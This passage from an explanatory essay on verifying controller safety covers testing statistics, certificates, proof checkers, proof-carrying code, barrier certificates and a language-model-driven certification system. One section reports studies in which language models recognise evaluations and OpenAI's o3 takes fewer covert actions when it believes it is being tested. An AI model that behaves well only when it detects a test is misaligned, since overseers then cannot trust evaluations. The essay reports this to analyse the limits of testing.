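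Littlewood and Strigini warn that no such limit exists for software in general, because a tiny difference in the input can send an ordinary program down a different path. The output of a network built from neurons like those in the tank controller never jumps, so a limit always exists, and anyone with the weights can calculate one. For large networks, though, the limits that are easy to calculate can be far higher than the true rate of change, which forces the tester to use a much finer grid. If the weights are hidden, or if the developer has added an ordinary rule such as "shut the inlet above 4 metres", the tester may have no usable limit.

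### What the count takes for granted

The formula for failure-free trials assumes that the tested system and the way people use it stay the same. Lorenzo Strigini restated this assumption in an online discussion quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025). He agreed with Kalra and Paddock that driving evidence alone takes a long time to justify an acceptable level of safety.

Test results may not hold when conditions change. The 840 hours of testing at ENEOS took place in January and February, so they could not show how the controller handles summer heat. Waymo's data come from cities without much snow, and its comparison with human drivers excludes freeways. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and elsewhere in May 2026 because of problems around construction sites. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no method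 for predicting a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

A new software version also weakens the evidence. Jackson and colleagues argue that any change to a car's code invalidates the statistics from the miles it has already driven. Their rule is strict, since most changes probably leave most behaviour as it was, but a repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes. Retraining is more drastic than an ordinary repair because it can alter every weight at once. Waymo assesses the safety of each software release before putting it on the road, then uses crash statistics as a check. Its 271.3 million miles were therefore driven by a succession of controllers.

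The trials also have to be independent, but those in a long run of one machine seldom are. If the tank starts at 3 metres, its level comes within a centimetre of 2.67 metres after ten minutes. An 840-hour run therefore contains 50,400 control decisions, but nearly all of them are made at almost the same level. Cars on the road encounter more varied conditions, but all the cars in a fleet may run the same software, so a new kind of roadworks can cause errors in many of them on the same day.

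Finally, the controller must behave in the test as it does in use. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software written to detect official emissions tests and switch on the full pollution controls only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The tank's single neuron could not follow such a rule, because its only input is the tank's level.

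A language model receives much more information, and it may be able to tell a test from ordinary use even if nobody designed it to. Needham and colleagues measured this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. In comparisons between one of each, the best model gave the test the higher probability of being a test 83% of the time, and people did so 92% of the time.

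Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, worked with OpenAI to find out whether a model behaves differently when it believes it is being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), they trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from its users. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, but o3 often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Covert actions became less common when the researchers altered this reasoning so that o3 took the situation for a test, and more common when they altered it so that o3 took the situation for real. They could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the model noticing the tests.

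These experiments show that, for some producers, the assumption that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use needs its own evidence. More tests of the same kind cannot provide that evidence, because a system that behaves well whenever it detects a test will pass all of them. The experiments covered conversations and office tasks, so they are not evidence that a language model would operate a valve differently during a test.

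### Getting more from each test

*Importance sampling* can reduce the number of tests needed by concentrating them where failures are likely and then correcting for the bias. Suppose an engineer suspects that the drone's flaw lies in the upper half of the range of all six numbers. That region fills 1/64 of the space. If the engineer is right, each sample from it is 64 times as likely to hit the faulty cube, and 100,000 samples will find the cube more than 99% of the time. The engineer then divides the observed failure rate by 64 to estimate the rate over the whole space. If the cube lies elsewhere, all the samples will miss it and the estimate will be zero. It is therefore safer to take some samples from the whole space as well.

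*Adaptive stress testing* uses a learning program to search for failures. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to test a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. The program chooses the disturbances in a simulation, such as the movements of another aircraft, and receives a higher reward the closer it comes to a collision and the more probable its disturbances are. This can uncover likely failures that random sampling would take very long to find. If the program finds no failures, the failure rate is still unknown, because a better search might have found some. Methods that look for certificates similarly use samples to discard bad candidates before anyone attempts a proof.

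Other methods do give guarantees, but only in proportion to the number of tests. In the *scenario approach*, which Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi developed for control engineering, the engineer chooses a design that works in N random cases and then bounds the chance that it fails in a new one. Suppose the tank's outflow varies at random. The engineer simulates N runs and draws a line at the highest level reached in any of them. If N is at least about ln(1/β)/ε, then with confidence 1 − β, the probability that a new run crosses the line is at most ε. This is the same formula as for failure-free trials, so 3,000 runs bound the probability at one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. A design with d adjustable numbers needs more runs, and (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d) is enough if the problem is convex.

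*Conformal prediction* gives a similar result by ranking the runs. If an engineer has made 999 runs and makes another under the same conditions, each of the 1,000 is equally likely to have reached the highest level, so the chance that the new run exceeds all the earlier ones is at most one in 1,000. This holds however the levels are distributed, but only if the conditions stay the same. Like the scenario approach, conformal prediction would need about a billion runs to support a claim of one in a billion.

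### What tests on the real machine can do

Many useful claims are much more modest than that. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear power guidelines that do not allow anyone to claim a failure rate better than one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. A demand is an occasion when the software has to act. About 30,000 realistic trials without failure would support that figure at 95% confidence. The plant relies on separate safety equipment for the rest of the reliability it needs.

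A single failed test can also refute a safety claim, regardless of the statistics. An observer can see that the tank has overflowed without understanding the controller. Jackson and colleagues describe testing as independent of the design process, so a mistaken assumption in the design need not carry over into the test. They also see this independence as a weakness, because testers who ignore the design cannot focus on its weakest points.

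Above all, engineers can test the real machine without equations for how it behaves. A proof applies to a description of the machine, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, and the description may be wrong. The ENEOS field test included the actual valves, sensors and weather, along with any effects the engineers had not thought of. A trial run could reveal that the tank's inlet valve tended to stick half open, even if nobody had allowed for this in the model.

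## Why checking a certificate does not depend on who produced it

A saboteur who supplies a controller may be able to hide a flaw from both inspectors and testers. Hiding the flaw does not help if the saboteur must also supply a certificate, because the user then relies on an argument with four premises rather than on what the producer is like or how the controller has behaved so far. As in the framework of Alkassar and colleagues, x is the input, y the answer, w the certificate and W the condition that the checker tests.

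1. For every x, y and w, if x is admissible and W(x, y, w) holds, then y is correct for x.
2. The checker accepts x, y and w only if W(x, y, w) holds.
3. The claim that the checker read is the claim that the user means, and its x is admissible.
4. The checker accepted.

W holds by premises 2 and 4, and x is admissible by premise 3. Premise 1 therefore implies that y is correct for the problem the user has in mind.

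None of these premises is about the producer. Premise 1 covers every possible certificate, whether it comes from an honest engineer, a buggy solver or someone who has spent a year looking for a false claim that might pass. A dishonest producer can withhold a certificate or choose whichever correct answer suits it best, but it cannot make a false claim pass if the premises hold.

Premise 1 is a mathematical statement, which somebody has to prove once for each kind of certificate. Premise 2 concerns a program and the computer it runs on, and real checkers have had bugs that made it false. Premise 3 is false if somebody wrote down the wrong claim or replaced the intended claim with an easier one. Proving premise 1 does not support the other two, so each needs its own argument.

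Premise 1 can fail even for a check that people have used for centuries. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes casting out nines, a test for multiplication that al-Khwarizmi included in his medieval book on algebra. The test adds up the digits of each number until a single digit remains. For 12 × 12 = 144, the digits of 12 give 3, and 3 × 3 = 9. The digits of 144 also give 9, so the test passes. It would also pass if the answer were given as 414, because reordering digits doesn't change their sum. The test shows only that the true product and the given answer leave the same remainder when divided by 9, so a dishonest producer could easily find a wrong answer that passes.

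The input x must also be admissible for a certificate to prove the answer correct. Suppose a program looks up a number in a list sorted in ascending order. If the number is missing, the program can return two neighbouring entries, one smaller and one larger, as a certificate. In the unsorted list 2, 1, 4, the entries 1 and 4 would pass as a certificate that 2 is missing, even though 2 is the first entry.

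### Three certificates worked by hand

A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by lines. Suppose we want to know whether we can colour every point red or green so that each line joins points of different colours. For a square with corners A, B, C and D, the answer is yes, and the certificate is a colouring with A and C red and B and D green. The checker confirms that each of the four lines has ends of different colours.

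If a line from A to C is added, the answer becomes no. The certificate is now the loop from A to B to C and back to A, which has three lines. Colours would have to alternate along the loop, so after an odd number of lines A would need the opposite of its starting colour. The checker confirms that the three lines exist, form a loop and are odd in number, without needing to try any colourings.

The next certificate shows that a number is the greatest common divisor of two others, meaning the largest whole number that divides both. For 252 and 198, the answer is 18, and the certificate is the pair of numbers 4 and −5. The checker confirms that 18 divides both numbers and that

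4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18.

Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide 4 × 252 − 5 × 198, which equals 18, so no common divisor can be larger than 18. The extended Euclidean algorithm, a small modification of Euclid's original method, finds the multipliers 4 and −5 along with the greatest common divisor.

Suppose a dishonest producer claims that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 9. A checker that tested only whether 9 divides both numbers would accept the claim. But the producer must also supply integers u and v for which 252u + 198v = 9. It cannot find them, however long it searches, because 252u + 198v is always a multiple of 18.

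The third certificate shows that a set of conditions has no solution. Take x + y ≤ 1, x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 1, where x and y are now ordinary unknown numbers. Written in the same direction, the conditions are

x + y ≤ 1, −x ≤ −1 and −y ≤ −1.

Adding the three conditions gives 0 ≤ −1, which is false. Any solution would satisfy all three and therefore their sum, so no solution exists. The certificate is the list of multipliers 1, 1 and 1, which are the number of times each condition is counted in the sum.

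The conditions of a larger problem can be written as Az ≤ b, where z is the list of unknowns, A is the table of their coefficients and b is the list of limits. The certificate is a list λ of nonnegative multipliers for which λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0. A negative multiplier would reverse an inequality. These are called Farkas multipliers after the mathematician Gyula Farkas, who proved that they exist whenever the conditions have no solution, so the method is complete as well as sound. The multipliers in the toy network of Desmartin and colleagues work similarly, with upper and lower bounds added to the equations.

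Such a certificate would have exposed an error that McConnell and colleagues report in version 4.2 of the mathematical software Mathematica. When used to find the smallest x that satisfies both x = 1 and x = 2, Mathematica returned 2, and for the largest it returned infinity. No such x exists, because subtracting one equation from the other gives 0 = 1.

### From proof checkers to proof-carrying code

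The mathematician N.G. de Bruijn conceived Automath, an early computer language for writing and checking proofs, in 1968 (Geuvers and Nederpelt, 2022, *Characteristics of de Bruijn's early proof checker Automath*). He distinguished between having a computer check a proof and having it find one. Programs that find proofs are often large and complicated, but a program that checks them only has to confirm that each step follows one of a few logical rules.

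Paulson (2022) explains in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* that *de Bruijn's criterion* requires a system to store each proof in full so that an independent program can check it later. He quotes Barendregt and Wiedijk's point in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics* that the checking program can be small even if a proof takes up several megabytes. Anyone who doubts the verdict can use a different checker or write one.

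The De Bruijn criterion separates the verdict from the search. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes a small teaching system in which the proof search may take a terrible route or contain a bug. The system announces success only if a small checker accepts the finished proof as a proof of the original statement, which is stored where the search cannot change it.

Most programs return an answer without a proof. Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, considered how to check such a program on a particular input. Their checker can make random choices and run the program again on other inputs. With high probability, it accepts if the program is right on every input and rejects if the program is wrong on the input being checked. If the program is right on that input but wrong on others, the checker may accept or reject.

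Blum and Kannan treat the program as a fixed function, which always gives the same output for the same input. Their guarantee therefore does not cover a dishonest producer that adapts its later answers to the checker's questions. A certificate avoids this problem because the producer must commit to one piece of data, and the checker asks nothing further.

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, applied the idea to code from strangers. The kernel of an operating system has full access to the computer's memory, and users sometimes want it to run small programs of their own. Necula and Lee proposed *proof-carrying code*, in which the user sends the program together with a proof that it obeys a safety policy. The process has four steps:

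1. The kernel's designers publish the policy, including the logical rules that a proof may use.
2. The user writes a program and finds a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The kernel works backwards through the program it has received and computes a logical statement, the *safety predicate*. Every instruction that reads or writes memory adds a condition to this statement.
4. The kernel checks that the proof establishes the statement, then runs the program without further safety checks.

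One of their examples shows what such a proof contains. The kernel keeps a tag at address r and a data word 8 bytes after it. A user's program may read both, but may change the data only if the tag is not zero. The program first computes r + 8 and later reads the tag at (r + 8) − 8, so the proof must show that this address equals r. Computer arithmetic wraps around when numbers get too large, so (r + 8) − 8 equals r only if r is a valid 64-bit number, which the policy guarantees. Checking the whole proof took 1.4 milliseconds.

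The kernel needs no signature to show who wrote the program. If somebody alters the code in transit, the safety predicate will probably change, and the old proof will no longer match it. If somebody alters the proof, it will normally be invalid or prove a different statement. If somebody alters both and the proof still matches the code, the new code obeys the policy too.

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, which examine each message arriving from a network and decide whether an application should receive it. The policy let a filter read only the message and a 16-byte working area, and write only to the working area. They wrote four filters in assembly language, which corresponds closely to the processor's instructions.

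| What the filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof (bytes) | Time to check (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet (IP) packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proof-finding program took 5 to 10 seconds to find each proof when it ran without help, thousands of times as long as checking the proof took. Necula and Lee call the program a toy, and it sometimes could not continue until a programmer added another fact about arithmetic.

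The filters also ran faster than the alternatives on a recording of 200,000 packets. The usual method, which interprets each filter step by step and checks every memory access, took about ten times as long. The proof-carrying filters were also about 25% faster than filters with safety checks inserted into their machine code. For the TCP filter, the time saved made up for the time spent checking the proof after 1,200 packets compared with the interpreter and after 28,000 compared with the inserted checks. The network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so this took roughly 1 second and 28 seconds, respectively.

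The experiment is good evidence that checking can take little computing time, but the filters were short and contained no loops. A program with loops also needs statements of what stays true on each pass through a loop, and Necula and Lee considered finding proofs automatically one of the most serious obstacles to wider use.

Their proof checker took up about five pages of code. The kernel also has to trust the logical rules and the code that computes the safety predicate. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2002) describes a later system in which all the trusted code, including the definition of safety, came to fewer than 2,700 lines.

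### A library that learned to justify its answers

Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher became interested in certificates because of a bug. In 1991, they added a program to their software library LEDA that decided whether a graph is planar, meaning that it can be drawn without any lines crossing. The method was known to be correct, and the program had passed tests on a small number of graphs. In 1993, a researcher sent them a graph that the program had declared non-planar, along with a drawing of it with no crossings. It took them some days to find the mistake.

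They concluded that a program should justify each answer in a way its user can easily check. McConnell and colleagues call a method that does so a *certifying algorithm*. For a planar graph, the new program returns the order of the lines around each point, which the checker can use to confirm that the graph can be drawn without crossings. For a non-planar graph, it returns one of two patterns that no planar graph contains. The first is five points, each joined to all the others. The second is two groups of three points, with each point joined to every point in the opposite group. The lines in either pattern may pass through additional points.

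To accept that a graph is non-planar, the user has to understand why nobody can draw these patterns without a crossing, which takes a short calculation. The user does not need to follow the much harder proof of Kuratowski's theorem, that every non-planar graph contains one of these patterns. Other theorems often split the same way, with an easy half that gives premise 1 and a hard half that shows the method is complete.

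The checkers are also much shorter than the programs. The planarity program has 900 lines and its checkers have 130. Another program, which pairs up as many points of a graph as possible, has 280 lines, and its checker has 26. Length is only a rough guide to reliability, but a programmer can review 26 lines far more thoroughly than 280.

Certificates also let testers try a program on any input. Testers normally need to know the right answer in advance, but with a certifying program, the checker shows whether each answer is right. Even after thousands of successes, the user knows only that those answers were correct, so the next answer still needs its own certificate.

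### When checking is cheaper than finding

The argument from the four premises holds even if checking takes as long as finding the answer. Any time saved is a separate benefit, and the amount varies. A program can two-colour a graph about as quickly as a checker can confirm the colouring, whereas a proof that took a mathematician years to find may take a computer seconds to check.

McConnell and colleagues explain why a fast check usually needs a certificate. If a checker could confirm a bare "yes" or "no" in less time than any program needs to find it, anybody could find the answer faster by submitting both and seeing which one passed.

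They also describe two designs that are of little use. In one, the certificate is a complete record of the producer's computation, and the checker confirms that the producer followed its program. This is easy to check, but premise 1 then amounts to the claim that the program is correct, which the user wanted to avoid proving. In the other, there is no certificate, and W states only that the answer is correct. Premise 1 is then trivial, but the checker has to solve the whole problem itself.

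If somebody has a formal proof that the program is correct, they can add it to the record. McConnell and colleagues show that every deterministic program with such a proof can produce certificates this way with little overhead. The result does not help with a training run or a language model, because nobody has proved that these always produce correct answers.

The difference between finding and checking is clearest in problems with true-or-false variables. Consider these conditions on a and b:

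- a or b is true
- a is true or b is false
- a is false or b is true

The conditions are *satisfiable*, which means some choice of values meets all of them. The choice "a and b are both true" is a certificate, and the checker only has to put these values into each condition. A certificate of this kind is never longer than the list of variables, although finding one may take a very long time.

Adding a fourth condition, that a is false or b is false, makes the conditions unsatisfiable. The certificate then has to exclude every choice, which takes three steps here. The first two conditions together require a to be true, whatever b is, and the last two require a to be false. These results contradict each other, so no choice works.

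A proof built from such steps, called a resolution proof, may be exponentially long for larger problems. Other kinds of proof can be shorter, but most computer scientists doubt that every unsatisfiable set of conditions has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. If it did, two classes of problems, NP and coNP, would be the same, and they believe the two are different.

Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek encountered both situations in one problem in 2016. They asked whether you can colour each whole number from 1 to n red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, is all one colour. (The squares of the two smaller numbers in a triple add up to the square of the largest.) You can for every n up to 7,824. The certificate for n = 7,824 is a list of 7,824 colours, which fits into 978 bytes.

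Up to 7,825, the answer is no. A cluster with 800 processor cores took about two days to establish this, and the proof took up almost 200 terabytes, about 200 billion times as much space as the colouring. The checker is still small, because it applies the same few rules at every step however long the proof is. But premise 4 is true only after somebody has stored the proof and run the checker on all of it. The researchers also published a compressed certificate of 68 gigabytes, from which others can reconstruct the full proof. The certificate is easier to send, but checking it takes more computing.

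Large certificates can still be practical. McConnell and colleagues cite a shortest round trip through 85,900 cities. The certificate shows that no shorter trip exists by dividing all possible trips into groups and giving a lower limit on the length of the trips in each.

Safety claims are more like the unsatisfiable case, because they are claims that no starting state leads to an unsafe one. Proving such a claim means ruling out failure in every run, although a single run is enough to show a failure. The proof can still be short. For the tank, a single number was enough because the equations were simple and the line at 4 metres covered every run.

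A hostile producer could send a certificate so large that the checker never finishes. A 2016 post on the blog *Mathematics and Computation* observes that in ordinary mathematics people give up on a proof once they have spent enough effort on it, but it considers proof-carrying code different because the other side may be an adversary. A checker can guard against this by limiting certificate size and checking time. With these limits, it rejects some true claims but accepts no additional false ones.

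### Checks that use random choices

Some checks save time by accepting a small chance of error. In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds published one for matrix multiplication. A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying two tables with n rows and n columns in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications. To check a producer's claim that the product of A and B is C, Freivalds's checker chooses a column x of n random zeros and ones and compares A(Bx) with Cx. This takes about 3n² multiplications, because the checker multiplies a table by a single column three times.

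Suppose the producer must multiply the matrix A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by the matrix B, with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). The correct product has rows (2, 1) and (4, 3), but the producer returns a matrix C with rows (2, 1) and (4, 5). If the checker chooses x = (0, 1), then Bx = (1, 0) and A(Bx) = (1, 3), but Cx = (1, 5), so it rejects. The choice (1, 1) also reveals the error, while (1, 0) and (0, 0) miss it. A checker that picks x at random from these four vectors has a one-half chance of catching the error.

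For any wrong C, the chance is at least that high. If C is wrong, the difference AB − C has at least one nonzero entry. With the other entries of x held fixed, changing the entry that multiplies this number from 0 to 1 changes the result for its row, so at most one of the two values can make that result zero. At least half of all choices of x therefore reveal the error.

If the checker repeats the test k times with new random choices, a wrong C passes every time with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. Twenty rounds reduce this bound to about one in a million. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, these twenty rounds take about 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for the ordinary method.

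Freivalds's test gives a much stronger guarantee than testing a controller on random samples. A controller may fail in a region so small that 100,000 samples miss it. In Freivalds's test, even one wrong number among a million makes the check fail for at least half of the checker's possible random choices. The probability of catching an error comes from those choices, so it doesn't depend on how the producer made the error or on any assumption about future conditions.

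The check works only if the producer cannot predict the checker's choices. A producer who knew the checker would use only x = (1, 0) could return the wrong matrix in the example and pass every time. Casting out nines has this weakness because everybody knows the checker will divide by 9. McConnell and colleagues repair it by dividing by a randomly chosen prime instead. For numbers of up to 308 digits, dividing by a random prime below 2³³ has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of missing a wrong product. The false answer 414 differs from the correct answer, 144, by 270, so dividing by any prime other than 2, 3 or 5 would expose it.

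With a random check, premise 2 becomes a statement about probability, so the number of attempts matters. If a producer can submit a million wrong matrices and keep whichever one passes, 20 rounds are too few, because the chance that at least one passes may be as high as about 60%. With 40 rounds, that chance falls to about one in a million. The number of rounds should therefore depend on how many attempts are allowed.

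### What a rejection means

A checker may reject because the answer is wrong, or because the certificate is wrong even though the answer is correct, as with the number 2 for the tank. McConnell and colleagues advise the user to discard the answer in both cases. The checker may also reject a true claim because the method is incomplete or the time limit has been reached.

To show that a controller is dangerous, the producer needs a different certificate. If the tank's overflow limit is lowered to 2.5 metres and its starting level can be anything up to 2 metres, the certificate can be the starting level of 2 metres. The checker calculates the next four levels as 2.2, 2.34, 2.438 and about 2.507 metres, so according to the model the tank overflows in the fourth minute. Another checker, or a person with a calculator, can repeat these four steps.

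Engineers therefore have three possible results: a proof of safety, a proof of danger and no proof of either. If they treat the third as a proof of danger, a dishonest producer could get a good controller condemned by submitting a useless certificate. If they use the controller anyway, the producer has no reason to supply a certificate. They can instead keep the controller out of use until a certificate passes, without concluding that the controller is unsafe. Until then, the machine may have to stand still or run on an older controller.

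### Whether attached proofs escape incompleteness

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, April 2026) argues that no fixed verifier can certify every safe case, however much computing power it has. It recommends attaching a proof to each case to get around this limit. If that were right, certificates would extend what a checker can establish in principle as well as saving it work.

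The argument uses *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string of symbols. A short program can print a million zeros, so they have low complexity, while a million random digits almost certainly have high complexity because they lack a pattern that would allow a shorter program.

Hasan's theorem is that no sound proof system can prove a statement of the form "x complies with the policy, and the complexity of x is greater than n" once n is large enough. Suppose a sound system could prove such a statement for a very large n. A short program could then search all possible proofs until it found a proof of such a statement, and print the x in it. This program would need only a fixed number of symbols plus enough to write down n, which is far fewer than n. So x would have a description of fewer than n symbols, and the proven statement would be false.

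The theorem is sound, but it is essentially a result Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. The difficulty lies entirely in proving that x is complex, and the policy plays no part in the argument. Hasan then concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases of high complexity. This does not follow, because it drops the statement about complexity that the theorem depends on.

The tank is a counterexample. Let the policy be the tank's run-time rule, that the next level, 0.9h + q, must not exceed 4 metres. If the level h and the inflow q each have a million random digits, the case has very high complexity. A checker still needs only one multiplication, one addition and one comparison to confirm compliance, here and in every other compliant case. The policy also satisfies Hasan's assumption that a fixed share of all cases comply, since more than 80% of the combinations of levels between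 0 and 4 metres and inflows between 0 and 1 are allowed.

The proposed remedy of attaching proofs also changes less than Hasan suggests, because it does not let the verifier certify any new cases. In his definition, a verifier certifies a case if there is a proof that its fixed proof checker accepts, so it could already certify every case for which a producer could attach such a proof. Attaching proofs moves the work of searching from the verifier to the producer, which can save an enormous amount of time.

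No sound checker that takes a finite time to check each certificate can have an acceptable certificate for every true claim of the form "program P never finishes". If one could, somebody could run P one step at a time and, after each step, submit the next possible certificate, starting with the shortest. Eventually, either P would finish or a certificate would pass. This would decide for every program whether it finishes, which Turing proved impossible in 1936. The checker's designers can add logical rules so that it accepts more true claims, but they then have to prove premise 1 again, and the same argument applies to the extended checker.

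Incompleteness does not make the checker accept false claims. It is also less of an obstacle for engineers than for mathematicians, who may need to settle one particular statement. If a controller is safe but nobody can certify it, engineers can ask the producer for a different one.

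## Certificates that a controller is safe

A safety claim covers every run from every starting state, and there are usually infinitely many runs. A certificate for a controller reduces the claim to a few conditions on individual states. A checker can confirm these conditions without predicting where the machine will be in an hour.

### The barrier theorem

The tank's level changes in steps of a minute. Many machines move continuously instead, so their models give the rate at which each state variable changes. Let W be a smooth function of the state that satisfies three conditions:

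1. W is at least 0 at every starting state.
2. W is negative at every unsafe state.
3. At every state where W = 0, the machine's motion makes W increase.

W is then a barrier certificate, and by the *barrier theorem*, a machine that begins in the starting set never enters the unsafe set.

To prove this, suppose a run did reach an unsafe state at some time T. W would be at least 0 at the start and negative at T. Because W changes continuously, there would be a last moment before T when W = 0, and W would be negative from then until T. But by condition 3, W is increasing at that moment, so it must be positive immediately afterwards. This is a contradiction, so no run reaches an unsafe state.

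The checker can test condition 3 without calculating any runs. If the state has two variables, x₁ and x₂, which change at the rates ẋ₁ and ẋ₂, the chain rule gives

dW/dt = (∂W/∂x₁)ẋ₁ + (∂W/∂x₂)ẋ₂.

The model supplies the two rates at each state, and ∂W/∂x₁ and ∂W/∂x₂ are the slopes of W in the two directions.

A checker would be unsound if it accepted every smooth W whose rate of change is zero or positive at the boundary. Suppose a machine has one state variable, x, which grows at a constant rate of 1, and the proposed certificate is W = −x³. The rate of change of W is −3x², which is 0 at the boundary x = 0, so this checker would accept it. But if the machine starts at x = −1, where W is 1, it crosses the boundary one second later and W turns negative.

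A machine that moves in steps can jump over the boundary without ever being on it. For such machines, condition 3 must therefore cover the whole region where W is at least 0, and require that W is still at least 0 after the next step. Setting W = 4 − h then gives the three conditions for the tank.

Cao and colleagues proved in Lean that these conditions imply safety for both continuous and stepwise machines. Lean is a proof assistant, a program for writing formal proofs. A small part of it, the proof kernel, checks every step. Their result is premise 1 in the argument for certificates, that a certificate meeting the checker's conditions establishes the claim.

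### Lyapunov functions

Engineers often also want to show that a machine settles at its target. The usual certificate is a Lyapunov function V, which is 0 at the target and positive everywhere else, and which decreases as the machine moves until it reaches the target.

The tank settles at 8/3 metres, or about 2.67. Let V be the squared distance from that level, (h − 8/3)². When the level h is at most 4 metres, the level a minute later is 0.7h + 0.8, which is 0.7 times as far from 8/3 as h is. V therefore shrinks to 49% of its value every minute.

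This does not show that the tank never overflows. V is about 7.1 when the tank is empty and about 5.4 at the overflow limit of 5 metres, so a jump from empty to overflowing could still decrease V. If, for some number c, V were at most c in every starting state and above c in every unsafe state, then c − V would also be a barrier certificate. No such c exists for this V, so the tank needs a separate barrier.

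### A controller and certificate from a language model

The main example of Cao and colleagues has two state variables, which change at the rates

ẋ₁ = x₂ + u₀

ẋ₂ = −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₁.

As before, the controller must keep its two inputs, u₀ and u₁, between −1 and 1, and the machine starts within 0.6 of the origin and must never come within 1 of the point (2, 2).

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the controller u₀ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²) and u₁ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²), together with the certificate

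W = 1 − x₁² − x₂².

W is zero on the circle of radius 1 around the origin, positive inside it and negative outside. The input limits and the barrier theorem give four *proof obligations*, which are separate statements that need proof. Cao and colleagues call them O1 to O4, and each has a short proof by hand.

O1 is the condition that the inputs stay within their limits. Since (1 − |x|)² is never negative, 1 + x² is at least 2|x|. The fraction |x|/(1 + x²) is therefore at most one half, so both inputs stay between −0.5 and 0.5.

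O2 states that W is at least 0 at every starting state. There, x₁² + x₂² is at most 0.36, so W is at least 0.64.

O3 is the statement that W is negative at every unsafe state. The point (2, 2) is about 2.83 from the origin, so no unsafe state is closer to the origin than about 1.83. W is therefore at most 1 − 1.83² there, or about −2.3.

O4 states that W increases wherever it is zero. The slopes of W are −2x₁ and −2x₂. Putting these, the model and the controller into the chain rule and collecting terms gives

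dW/dt = 2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + (0.2x₁² − 1.4)x₁x₂ + 0.4(1 + cos x₁)x₂².

On the circle, x₁² + x₂² = 1, which limits each part of the sum:

- Neither x₁² nor x₂² exceeds 1, so the denominators are at most 2. The two fractions are therefore at least x₁² and x₂², which add up to 1.
- The bracket 0.2x₁² − 1.4 lies between −1.4 and −1.2, and x₁x₂ lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Their product is at least −0.7.
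- The last term is never negative, because a cosine is never below −1.

The total is at least 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, so W increases everywhere on the circle. The true minimum rate is about 0.83, but the bound of 0.3 is enough because the theorem requires only a positive rate.

These calculations use the model, the controller and W, but no fact about GPT-5.6 Sol.

The conditions do depend on the controller. At the point (0.8, 0.6) on the circle, W rises at a rate of about 0.94 with the controller running. With both inputs switched off, the two fractions disappear from the sum and W falls at a rate of about 0.37, so W does not certify the machine without this controller. With the controller, W proves more than the specification requires, since the conditions still hold if the machine starts anywhere within the circle of radius 1.

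Cao and colleagues' system, LLM2Cert, automates these checks. It first gives most obligations to SMT solvers, which search for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. The solver looks for a state that violates the obligation, and if it reports that none exists, LLM2Cert counts the obligation as proved.

Solvers settled O1, O2 and O3. O4 contains a cosine, which two of the four solvers cannot handle. A third requires limits on the state variables, but this specification has none. The fourth timed out after 30 seconds.

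LLM2Cert then used GPT-5.6 Sol to write a Lean proof of O4. The first attempt gave an incomplete name for a fact in Lean's library, and the second used the right fact with the wrong syntax. The kernel accepted the third, which follows the same steps as the proof by hand. Such mistakes cause delays, but they can't make a false obligation pass. The language model may write only the proof, not the statement, and LLM2Cert rejects any proof that leaves a gap or assumes more than Lean's standard axioms.

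### Results on 105 systems

Cao and colleagues tested LLM2Cert on 105 problems. They took 80 from earlier publications, made 11 by extending some of these and designed 14 themselves. The problems require proofs of safety, of settling at a target, or of staying within a region. LLM2Cert could propose up to five candidates for each and had 40 minutes in total.

It verified 81 of the 105, including 45 of the 54 safety problems. It did best on the published problems, verifying 66 of 80, and verified 8 of the 14 new ones, which have five to ten state variables. A single proposal without feedback would have been enough for 63 problems. The other 18 required telling the language model what had gone wrong and letting it revise the proof or propose a new candidate.

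To compare solvers with Lean, the researchers rechecked the 81 successful certificates in different ways, allowing the solvers or Lean alone up to 15 minutes per obligation. A *polynomial* system uses only addition, subtraction and multiplication, while others include functions such as cosines.

| Checking method | Polynomial systems verified, of 41 | Other systems verified, of 40 | Average time per verified certificate |
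|---|---|---|---|
| SMT solvers only | 41 | 18 | 3.7 seconds |
| Lean only | 30 | 34 | 579 seconds |
| Both, chosen for each obligation | 41 | 40 | 119 seconds |

The last row is complete by construction, because the 81 certificates are those the combined method had already verified. In the first row, solvers alone left 22 of the 81 unresolved, and raising the time limit from 30 seconds to 15 minutes added only one success.

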